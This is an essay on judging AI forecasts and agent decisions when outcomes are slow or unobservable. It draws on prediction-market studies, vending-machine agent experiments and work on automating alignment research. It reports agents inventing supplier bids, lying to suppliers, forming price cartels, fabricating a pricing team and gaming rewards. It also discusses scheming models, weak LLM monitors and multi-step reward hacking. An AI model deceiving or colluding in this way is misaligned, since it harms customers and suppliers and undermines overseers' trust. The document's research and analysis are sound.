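This assurance often works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, but those who also received the assurance said 47%. In a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee, 40% of participants voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the assurance lowered the 81% only to 66%. Lehmann objects that these results show what happens when people believe such an assurance, whatever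 the payment formula. The assurance may also be false, because honesty pays best only if others are honest.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a method of the same name, which divides good forecasters into two teams and pays them for predicting the other team's median forecast. Like the other methods, it has bad equilibria. If three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and are paid only if they agree, they could all say zero to avoid the work. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster who is known to work hard can prevent this, since the others must then work hard to match that person's answer.

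Forecasters may also hold back information that the other team lacks, such as an article in a little-known language. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This assumes that they search independently, and if none of them reads the language, they will all miss it.

In the main test, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten forecasting questions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to be rewarded by reciprocal scoring, rewarded by a proper scoring rule based on the outcomes, or not rewarded for accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group was slightly less accurate than the proper scoring rule group, but chance could explain the difference, and both were more accurate than the group with no reward. The reciprocal scoring group spent as long on the questions and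 consulted as many sources as the proper scoring rule group.

This is encouraging, but the participants were predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, rather than those of people like themselves. The participants might reasonably have treated these answers as close to the truth. Two teams of equal ability might behave differently, and experienced forecasters might be better at finding ways to cheat.

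Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of superforecasters how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams estimated deaths with each policy imposed immediately and without it. Asking about an imposed policy avoids a familiar problem with conditional markets, that governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. The teams gave similar answers, and the researchers consider the resulting ranking of policies sensible even in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies that governments did not adopt, and the teams' agreement is only weak evidence that they were right.

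### The evidence for self-resolving markets

Two experiments have tested simpler self-resolving markets, which settle at their closing price. In a 2020 trial by Ahlstrom-Vij, participants saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share that were black. The self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. However, few participants passed a test on the rules, so many may not have known which kind of market they were in.

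Slamka and colleagues divided 78 people among an ordinary market and three markets that did not use the outcome. Those three did slightly worse than the ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. The ordinary market also did badly, so the participants may have known too little for any market to do well. Neither experiment used the payment rule later proposed by Srinivasan and colleagues, who say that testing their own design is the most important next step.

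Psychologists bet in prediction markets on which results would hold up in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies. The markets predicted 75% of the results correctly. The repeat studies took much longer than planned, so the organisers settled the bets at the final market prices. No trader objected, which suggests that they thought this fair. However, these markets provide no evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders expected the real results to determine their pay when they placed their bets.

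Lehmann doubts that anything keeps the price accurate in a market settled at its own closing price, since traders can profit from any price they expect others to accept. In his review, he concludes that organisations should not yet use any of these methods in science, policy or business. Most are too complicated to explain, and people cannot respond to an incentive they do not understand. He also argues that the methods should be compared with simply asking people what they think, which often works well.

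The best evidence that such payments can motivate people comes from peer betting, which Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained fully to their participants. People guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could do extra work to draw a marble from the true box before deciding. Those whose pay depended on other people's answers did more of this work than people paid a flat amount, but less than people who bet directly on which box was true. More work led to better guesses. But few business questions offer clues as simple and independent as a marble drawn from a box.

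An organisation that can check even a few answers has a better option. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will check a forecast. A funder could ask for forecasts about a hundred proposals, carry out ten chosen at random and multiply the scores for those by ten. Forecasters would not know in advance which forecasts would be scored. This does not help the Austrian firm, which entered Poland and cannot check what would have happened if it had stayed out.

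A forecaster also cannot collect a reward for correctly predicting a catastrophe that stops all payments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for such long-range risks. Reciprocal scoring can pay forecasters promptly, but nobody has shown that it makes forecasts of rare catastrophes more accurate.

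### Copies of one AI model

A company that can't find enough people for a self-resolving market could run a thousand copies of one AI model overnight, but the copies would share the same training and so would be likely to misread the same evidence in the same way. Kohli's panel of nine LLMs was worth only about two independent judges even though it included seven model families, and copies of a single model would probably do worse.

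Suppose five copies read the same market report, which has a 70% chance of being right. The first copy moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70. If each of the others treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, and the forecast rises to 0.84, 0.93, 0.97 and then 0.99, even though the evidence still supports only 0.70. The payment rule makes this worse, because the copies that raised the forecast early earn money when later copies raise it further.

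If the copies take into account that they have all read the same report, they will correctly leave the forecast at 0.70, but the firm could have got that forecast from one copy.

The company could give each copy different documents. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) sets up a similar market, in which three LLM traders have private information and bet on whether a firm's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on three facts, such as whether sales in one country exceed 1 million, and the instructions state that these facts are independent. An experiment's designer can ensure that they are, but in a real market, different documents may rest on the same source, and copies may make the same mistake about all of them.

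Copies of a model can also coordinate without exchanging messages, since each can guess what the others will do from what it would do itself. This makes a bad equilibrium easier to reach. It is particularly worrying when the copies are judging whether that model's advice was good, because they may share the error that produced the advice.

A system that knows more than the other forecasters has a different reason to be dishonest. Suppose it has found strong evidence that staying out would have been better, and believes 0.9. The people who report after it do not understand the evidence and return the forecast to 0.5. Its honest move from 0.5 to 0.9 then earns

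0.5 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.51.

The forecaster would have lost nothing by repeating a forecast of 0.5. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that later forecasters can infer from a forecast alone what the earlier forecaster knew. Assessors less capable than the system cannot rely on being able to do this, and a system trained on these payments would learn to predict what the assessors will believe.

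### Replaying past questions

A quicker way to test an AI system's forecasting is to choose a past date, give the system only what was known then, and ask about events that have since happened. An assessor can score hundreds of such forecasts in a day, but it is hard to keep the system from knowing the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it can find them.

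Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the researcher already knows the answer in 2025, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another had a similar flaw. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be worse, because news reports tend to cover things that happened. On one such set, even simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

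Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are limited to earlier pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although few people connected the date with politics before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One page was misdated. Another was an old page about the Electoral College, and the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later. Removing pages that mention later events would not exclude this second page.

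A model's training data may also contain the answer, even if the event happened after the official cutoff date. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events that happened after the model's release.

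*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, July 2026) is a test that deals with the search problem by using a fixed archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Its questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. For each question, the researchers chose a past date, and the software kept the model from seeing anything posted after it.

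Nine openly available models answered 216 questions with and without the archive. About half the correct answers were yes. A model that always said 50% would have an average squared penalty of 0.25, and five of the nine did worse than that without the archive. Access to the archive improved the scores of eight models. The best result was for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, whose penalty fell from 0.234 to 0.179.

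The archive helped most with sports and awards and did the most harm with entertainment. Many entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would reach number one. Most songs do not, and models without the archive usually predicted no. Models with the archive counted the fan enthusiasm in it as evidence that the song would reach number one.

These figures probably overstate how useful the archive would be in practice. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, one of the nine models they tested, search the archive for evidence on both sides of each question, and kept only the questions where it rated the evidence for the actual outcome as strong. A forecaster facing a new question cannot know whether the archive contains such evidence. The median gap between the chosen date and the end of betting was also only 23 days, so the test is weak evidence about forecasts of a firm's profits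 three years ahead.

A fixed archive also does not remove what a model learned in training. Ye and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing models older than the questions. Testing a model trained in the summer of 2026 would require questions about later events and a newer archive to search, since the current one ends in January.

A replay shortens the wait for a delayed outcome, but it cannot show what would have happened under a different decision. An assessor can ask a model to predict, from information available in 2023, how much the Polish branch would earn by 2026, and compare the prediction with the accounts. But no record shows what the firm would have earned if it had stayed in its home market. A model could therefore predict the results of many market entries correctly and still be bad at judging which firms should have stayed out.

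Past randomised trials can partly solve this problem. An assessor could ask a model that knew nothing of the Kenyan trial's results to predict how the AI assistant would affect weak and strong business owners. The trial's control group shows how, on average, the owners would have done without the assistant. But there are few such trials of large business decisions, and a model that predicts well for small firms in Kenya might not do so for a manufacturer in Austria.

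### Consistency checks

An assessor can find some mistakes in forecasts without seeing the outcome. If an adviser gives a 70% chance that staying out would have been better and, when asked separately, a 40% chance that it would not, the two add up to 110% instead of 100%. Whatever the true probability is, the two answers must be wrong by at least ten percentage points in total. An assessor can make this check even when the system knows far more than they do.

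Many checks on forecasts don't require knowing the outcome. The chance that a firm enters Poland and makes a profit cannot exceed the chance that it enters. The chance of a recession should equal the average of its chances with and without a rise in interest rates, weighted by how likely the rise is. Forecasts should also not drift in a predictable direction. If an adviser's estimates for new ventures usually start at 50% in January and rise to 60% by June, the adviser should have said 60% in January.

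Passing these checks shows very little about accuracy. An adviser who gives a 90% chance that staying out would have been better and a 10% chance that it would not is consistent, even if the right figures are 10% and 90%. Paleka and colleagues describe a more deliberate case, in which a forecaster who thinks an election is evenly balanced picks a winner and bases every other political forecast on that guess. The forecasts are perfectly consistent with each other, but they will be among the best in the test half the time and badly wrong the other half.

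Training a system to pass the checks would also make them less useful. The system could learn to answer one question carelessly and calculate the other answers from it. An assessor would then find no contradictions, even though the forecasts were no better than before.

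## AI agents running a shop

Sometimes an outcome is prompt and easy to measure but shows little about the decisions that led to it. After an AI agent has run a shop for a year, the shop's owner can read the result from the bank balance, but the balance does not show which of the agent's thousands of actions made money and which lost it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have studied agents running simulated and real shops since 2025. The best agents now make a good profit in simulation, but the real shops have struggled.

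### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each of several LLMs a simulated vending machine and $500. The agent had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices and tell a helper program when to restock the machine. Another LLM wrote the wholesalers' replies. The agent paid a $2 daily fee, and the run ended early if it could not pay for ten days in a row. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the season, the day of the week and the weather, with some random variation. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

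The strongest model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.

Most failures began when an agent assumed that goods had arrived because the delivery date had come, then got an error when it tried to stock them that morning. It only needed to wait, but many agents never recovered. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

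A newer version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their bank balance at the end. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the newer version also adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The latest leaderboard gives these averages over five runs.

| Model | Final balance |
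|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

The two Claude models differ by only $245, much less than the margin of error on either figure, so their order means little. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra earned.

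### A fridge in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler without telling the agent.

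Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

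The shop's steepest loss came from metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked Claudius for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost, bought many of them and offered them for less than it had paid.

Someone who saw only the balance at the end of the month would not know how much money the shop had lost on the cubes. Even someone who knew might blame the wrong decision. Stocking cubes was probably reasonable, because people wanted them and might have paid well. The mistake was to quote prices without research. The shop's later results support this reading. It made a profit on some types of cube after Anthropic showed the agent the purchase price of every item and Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave cubes itself.

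### Too many changes at once

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, describes a shop with few loss-making weeks by the end. Anthropic had switched to newer models, rewritten the instructions and given Claudius better tools for research, stock control and customer records. It had also added one agent to sell custom merchandise and another, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

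These changes overlapped in a single business, so nobody can tell from its profits how much each one helped. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and the shop gave up the entire price each time. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO", although anyone who compared profits before and after the chief executive arrived might have given it the credit.

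An agent's results depend partly on its customers. Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system. The agent they tested started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The reporters were trying to trick it, so the loss is weak evidence of how it would have done with ordinary customers.

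### Credit assignment

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a shared result. It is a central difficulty in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. If the only reward is the final balance, a harmful action in a profitable year receives the same reward as a useful one.

Suppose an agent gives a needless discount in March, which costs $200, and signs a supplier contract in April that saves $1,000. The shop ends the year $800 better off than it would have been without either, so training on the balance encourages both. Over many runs, training can separate them, because the agent will sometimes give the discount without signing the contract. But if final balances vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of $2,000, the number of runs needed to detect the $200 loss is about

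n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 2,000² / 200² ≈ 1,570

with the discount, and as many without it. A mistake that cost $2,000 would need only about 16 of each, so training on the balance may correct disasters long before it corrects small bad habits.

In the most successful run of Backlund and Petersson's original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the vending machine from its own storage. Another run ended with more cash but a lower total value, so which run was best depended on whether unsold stock counted.

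The balance also leaves out harm to other people. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers while reaching its high score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but also made less money. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. These results show why a company should not choose an agent by its balance alone, though they cover only a few models from one company and do not prove that dishonesty increases profit.

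### Rerunning a decision

In a simulation, an assessor can find out what would have happened without the discount. They save the state of the shop just before the agent offers the discount, run the simulation forward from there many times with it and many times without it, and compare the average balances. This needs fewer runs than comparing whole years, because every run shares the same earlier history. Using the same weather in both sets of runs also removes some of the luck.

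Backlund and Petersson reran their simulation with different settings. When they removed the daily fee, for instance, sales did not increase, apparently because the agent kept waiting for the next day instead of working. An assessor could also rerun a simulation with a single decision changed. *AutoVend* (2026), another test of vending-machine agents, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and cites recent work that traces gains and losses to particular actions.

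However, a rerun only shows how a discount affects simulated customers. In the original Vending-Bench, the sales formula did not depend on how the shop had treated its customers the week before. In the real office, people cited other customers' discounts to argue for lower prices. A rerun would have included the money lost on the first sale but not the later requests that the discount encouraged.

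The trial in Kenya compared hundreds of business owners with a control group. Project Vend began with a single fridge in Anthropic's office, so it had no second shop for comparison, and nobody can rerun the month. Anthropic could have allowed discounts only on randomly chosen days, as websites do when they test prices, but employees who got a discount on Monday might have refused to pay full price on Tuesday, which would have skewed the results. This method also can't test a one-time decision, such as a single large order of metal cubes.

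### Approving each step

An assessor can also score actions as they happen. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes that an overseer judge how much each action improves the agent's future prospects. Reinforcement learning normally rewards an action for everything that follows it. Under this method, the reward for an action is

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of the benefit still to come. Nothing that happens later changes the score.

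Suppose the immediate reward is the change in the shop's cash. If the agent buys $100 of drinks and the overseer expects them to sell for $160, the total reward is −$100 + $160 = $60. The agent therefore learns to restock, even though it is trained only on the reward for each step. If it sells a customer $50 of store credit for $1 and the overseer expects the credit to cost the shop $50, the total reward is $1 − $50 = −$49.

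The method aims to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its overseers would not want. For example, an agent judged on its December balance might sell store credit all autumn because customers will not spend it until January. Training on the balance would reward the whole plan. Step-by-step approval gives the agent no incentive to learn a plan whose purpose the overseer does not understand, because the steps earn no extra approval. The agent can still exploit the overseer's mistakes about a single step, but *MONA* argues that this problem is easier to address.

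Training on approval also limits an agent more capable than its overseer to plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee. If a supplier contract would save $5,000 but the overseer expects it to lose $200, the agent learns to turn it down.

Approval is also of little use if the overseer has the same weaknesses as the agent. Claudius needed Seymour Cash's permission to treat customers leniently, which gave Seymour Cash a job similar to the overseer's in MONA, although this was not a MONA experiment. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it.

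Human overseers can catch such mistakes, but they cannot read everything. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000 and no meaningful profit. A human reviewer stopped one agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its research for a customer who was only pretending to have $1 million. Staff could read almost every conversation with customers, but not all of the agents' reasoning and messages to one another. They used other LLMs to look for obvious problems. To save money, staff gave these monitors only short stretches of the record, so the monitors often could not check whether an agent's statements were true.

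### Rating an action after a simulated future

One of these agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" during which it sold every item for $1, including $50 store credits. A customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000. The agent agreed and let him pay the $1,000 with the credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. A customer had asked the agent to include ratings in its messages, and it rated this buyer 10 out of 10 for both trust and business.

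A rater who had seen what happened next would have scored the sale very differently. *Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a method proposed in 2025, is meant to provide that hindsight without the wait. A simulator generates possible consequences of an action, and the rater sees them before scoring it. In this case, the rater might see a customer demanding $50,000 of goods from a shop with about $1,000 in the bank.

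The method depends on the simulator predicting the important consequences correctly. Suppose the customer had paid the $1,000 in cash and each dollar of credit he spent cost the shop a dollar. The shop would make money only if he spent less than 2% of his credit. A simulator that predicted he would spend 1% would show a $500 profit, and the rater might approve. The real customer spent just over 2% almost immediately, using $1,000 to pay for the credit itself and $13 for other orders.

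An LLM that simulates customers may treat them as more trustworthy than they are, as the agent did. Training the agent with that simulator would then teach it to prefer actions whose harm the simulator leaves out. An assessor can check the simulator against real consequences that arrive within days, but accurate predictions of next week's sales do not show that it can predict the third year of a lease.

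### Scoring the process

Graders can assess the recorded steps without predicting the future. Wang and colleagues at Apodex developed a process score that covers six abilities: using tools, correcting errors, weighing alternatives, staying consistent, supporting claims with evidence and recognising where a conclusion stops applying. The graders' criticisms can also go into a note that helps the system try again but doesn't reveal the correct answer.

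On such a score, Claudius would have lost marks as soon as it quoted cube prices without research, whatever happened to the cubes afterwards. Experience in the shop gives this approach some support. Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

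Wang and colleagues also measure outcomes, while changing one component at a time. On a test of finding new uses for existing drugs, they gave two models a specialised set of biomedical tools and data. The average score rose by 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and by 7.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because they compared each model with and without these resources, they could attribute the gains to them. Anthropic could not attribute gains this way in its shop.

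Assessors who score an agent's process assume that good methods usually lead to good results, and they can test this only on tasks whose results they know. Even if the assumption holds, a sound process can sometimes end badly. For example, an agent could research the cost of metal cubes, ask staff what they would pay and set a sensible price, but still be left with unsold cubes when staff lost interest in them.

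An agent can also learn to look careful. When a customer questioned the prices at one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b replied that a pricing team reviewed and documented every change. It then named four team members, none of whom existed. A grader who relied on the agent's description would have rated the pricing process highly.

Apodex's graders read the record of what a system did, so they would see that no such review took place. But Apodex removes the system's private reasoning from the record so that the score reflects only visible behaviour. In the pricing case, the agent made up the four names in its private reasoning before giving them to the customer. Removing that reasoning would have hidden the clearest evidence that the agent invented the team rather than misremembered it.

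### Actions that nobody can undo

The agent's Happy Hour offers included a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By the agent's own doubtful estimate, the goods would have cost $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It cancelled the orders after someone questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance. Cancelling saved the shop from ruin because the shop could still refuse to supply the goods.

Andon Labs' next shop was much harder to back out of. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run the shop. The rent alone comes to $270,000 over the lease. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives an early loss of about $13,000. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit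 to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. But the founders told Observer that they wanted to find out what the agent could and could not do, so they may consider the shop a success even if it loses money.

Suppose the landlord had also offered a monthly contract at $10,000. If the shop closed after six months, the monthly contract would cost $60,000, compared with $270,000 for the lease, assuming the landlord enforced it in full. If the shop stayed for three years, the monthly contract would cost $360,000. The monthly contract is cheaper on average if the chance of closing after six months is above 30%. But if the shop survived, an agent that had chosen the monthly contract would finish with $90,000 less than one that had signed the lease. An assessor who saw only that balance would judge the monthly contract wasteful,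 even if it had been a sensible precaution.

An agent that takes many actions also has many chances to make a mistake it cannot reverse. If each of 2,000 actions independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing permanent damage, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An overseer who stopped nine out of ten of these mistakes would reduce that chance to about 18%. A later score, even if accurate, could help train the next agent but could not repair the damage.

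It therefore makes sense to require approval before an agent takes any step that nobody can undo. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could browse websites but could not pay for anything without a human's approval. This rule works for purchases because a payment is easy to recognise. It would not have stopped the Happy Hour sale, in which the agent promised away $50,000 in an ordinary chat message.

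## Using AI research to decide whether the next model is safe

Human approval of irreversible steps only helps if the approver can judge them. Releasing a very capable AI model may be irreversible, and AI agents now do some of the research that informs the decision. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent is trying to mislead anyone. Reviewers may miss errors in individual studies, and people may become overconfident when they combine the results.

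Others have some evidence for being more hopeful. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers had reduced all ten of the safety failures it assigned them. AI agents can evidently find ways to improve a model's scores on safety tests. The dispute is mostly about how well those scores predict the behaviour of a more capable model once people rely on it.

### A chain of safety assessments

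Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which many copies of one model, Agent N, work with human researchers to do this research on its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

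The plan is attractive because nobody has to assess a vastly superhuman system in a single step. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, its predecessor should be able to do most of the research needed to judge whether it is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the research could look convincing but contain serious errors nobody notices, leaving the company wrongly confident that the successor is safe. The plan could also fail because the first agent is already scheming and sabotages the work, or because the research finds no way to make the successor safe, but they set both possibilities aside.

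They expect these errors to come from *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Interpreting an experiment is often such a task, while writing its code usually isn't, because people can run the code. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive its users and show that a detector catches it. Someone must then judge whether the detector would also catch a much larger model that had learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

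Scientists have often made such judgements badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light, despite having little evidence. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually changed their minds, but a company may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment.

### Feedback that is too dangerous to collect

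Griffin (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Researchers often have to trade direct feedback against safe feedback. For example, giving patients a new drug shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may respond differently from people.

Researchers working to make AI more capable can get feedback fairly safely at every stage. A research idea is hard to judge from a description, but a company can try it and see whether benchmark scores rise, and later whether profits do. If the idea fails, the company loses money and perhaps faces a lawsuit. Griffin claims only that collecting this kind of feedback is safe, not that more capable AI is.

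A company has no safe way to run the final test of alignment research, which is to release a superhuman model. If the model is misaligned, the company cannot wait for a catastrophe and then retrain it. Human evaluators can judge the research instead, but an agent trained to satisfy them may just learn to write convincing papers. If agents get better feedback on capabilities than on alignment, alignment research could fall too far behind capabilities research to be useful, even if alignment is solvable.

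This argument is strongest for failures that would be disastrous the first time they happened. Many failures are milder, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tests, and people can notice them and fix the next version. But people may not learn much from these failures about a model that behaves well until it has the power to do serious harm.

### Errors inside a single study

An agent can make a mistake in one study, which Bowkis and colleagues call an output-level failure. Human researchers make mistakes too, but an agent's might be harder to find for several reasons. One is optimisation pressure, because training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

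Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who noticed the file name could easily change it, but a model might also recognise a test from clues too subtle for a human to see.

Some future arguments for a model's safety may rely on concepts that people do not understand at all. Agents can also produce research so quickly that reviewers may have to rush. If agents also design the measures that other agents try to score well on, a flaw in one measure would affect every later study that used it.

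These are reasons to expect a problem, but they do not show how large it is. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, and the human graders in the NeurIPS experiment easily rejected both of the agents' papers. But errors that nobody has noticed are difficult to count. One test Bowkis and colleagues propose is to have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would measure how often reviewers catch deliberate errors, although accidental ones might be easier or harder to catch.

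### Ten studies that share an assumption

Even if each study is sound on its own, an assessment can also go wrong when people combine the studies without allowing for what those studies have in common. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure.

Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. They run ten studies that look for signs of scheming, and the model passes them all. A model that was not scheming would always pass, while a scheming model would pass each study half the time. Each pass therefore halves the odds that the model is scheming.

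Imagine 100,000 models like this one, of which 20,000 are scheming. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About 20 scheming models pass, along with the 80,000 that are not scheming, so the probability that a model with ten passes is scheming is

20 / 80,020 ≈ 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every one of them anyway. Perhaps they all rely on one theory of why language models behave as they do. About 2,000 of the scheming models then pass because the assumption is false, and about 18 more pass by luck. The probability becomes

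2,018 / 82,018 ≈ 2.5%,

which is about a hundred times higher. In general, if ε is the chance that the shared assumption is false, the odds of scheming after n passes are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (ε + (1 − ε) / 2ⁿ).

When ε is 10%, even a thousand more studies of the same kind cannot bring the probability below 2.4%. One study that halved the odds without relying on the shared assumption would lower it to about 1.2%, and evidence that reduced ε from 10% to 1% would lower it to 0.3%. A company with many agents should therefore have them spend more time testing the shared assumption than repeating studies that depend on it.

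Finding the assumption is the hard part. Agents built from the same model have the same training, human reviewers have similar biases, and studies in the same field use similar methods. Two papers that use the same technique are obviously connected, but other connections are harder to spot.

Comparing studies in pairs may not reveal that their errors are connected. Suppose each of three studies misses a scheming model half the time, and any two of them both miss it a quarter of the time, as independent studies would. All three could still miss it a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if they were independent. This happens if four cases are equally likely: all three studies miss it, only the first does, only the second does, or only the third does.

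A company can map the known connections in a safety case with a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram that shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions and attaches probabilities to them. In the example above, the ten studies would all be linked to one assumption with a 10% chance of being false. But someone has to think of the assumption, and the 10% is a judgement. The company could also ask an agent to choose a few key studies, which would simplify the connections, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

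### The case for automating the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he considers failure "unfortunately plausible". In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that the first goal should be AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. People would not yet have to check the work of a superintelligence, and many fast, expert-level AI researchers could then help with the harder problems.

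He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they only need to check whether a number goes up. Biology and physics require more judgement, because researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But experiments can test rival interpretations, and people have a good record in such fields. In philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and they often still disagree.

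Much alignment research can be tested by experiment, as in biology or physics. For example, researchers can test whether a detector finds planted deception, then change the conditions and see whether it still works. Carlsmith thinks that when AI agents do this kind of research, people should be able to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate other experimental science. The agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods for overseeing AI, including methods that might help people judge the more philosophical parts of alignment research.

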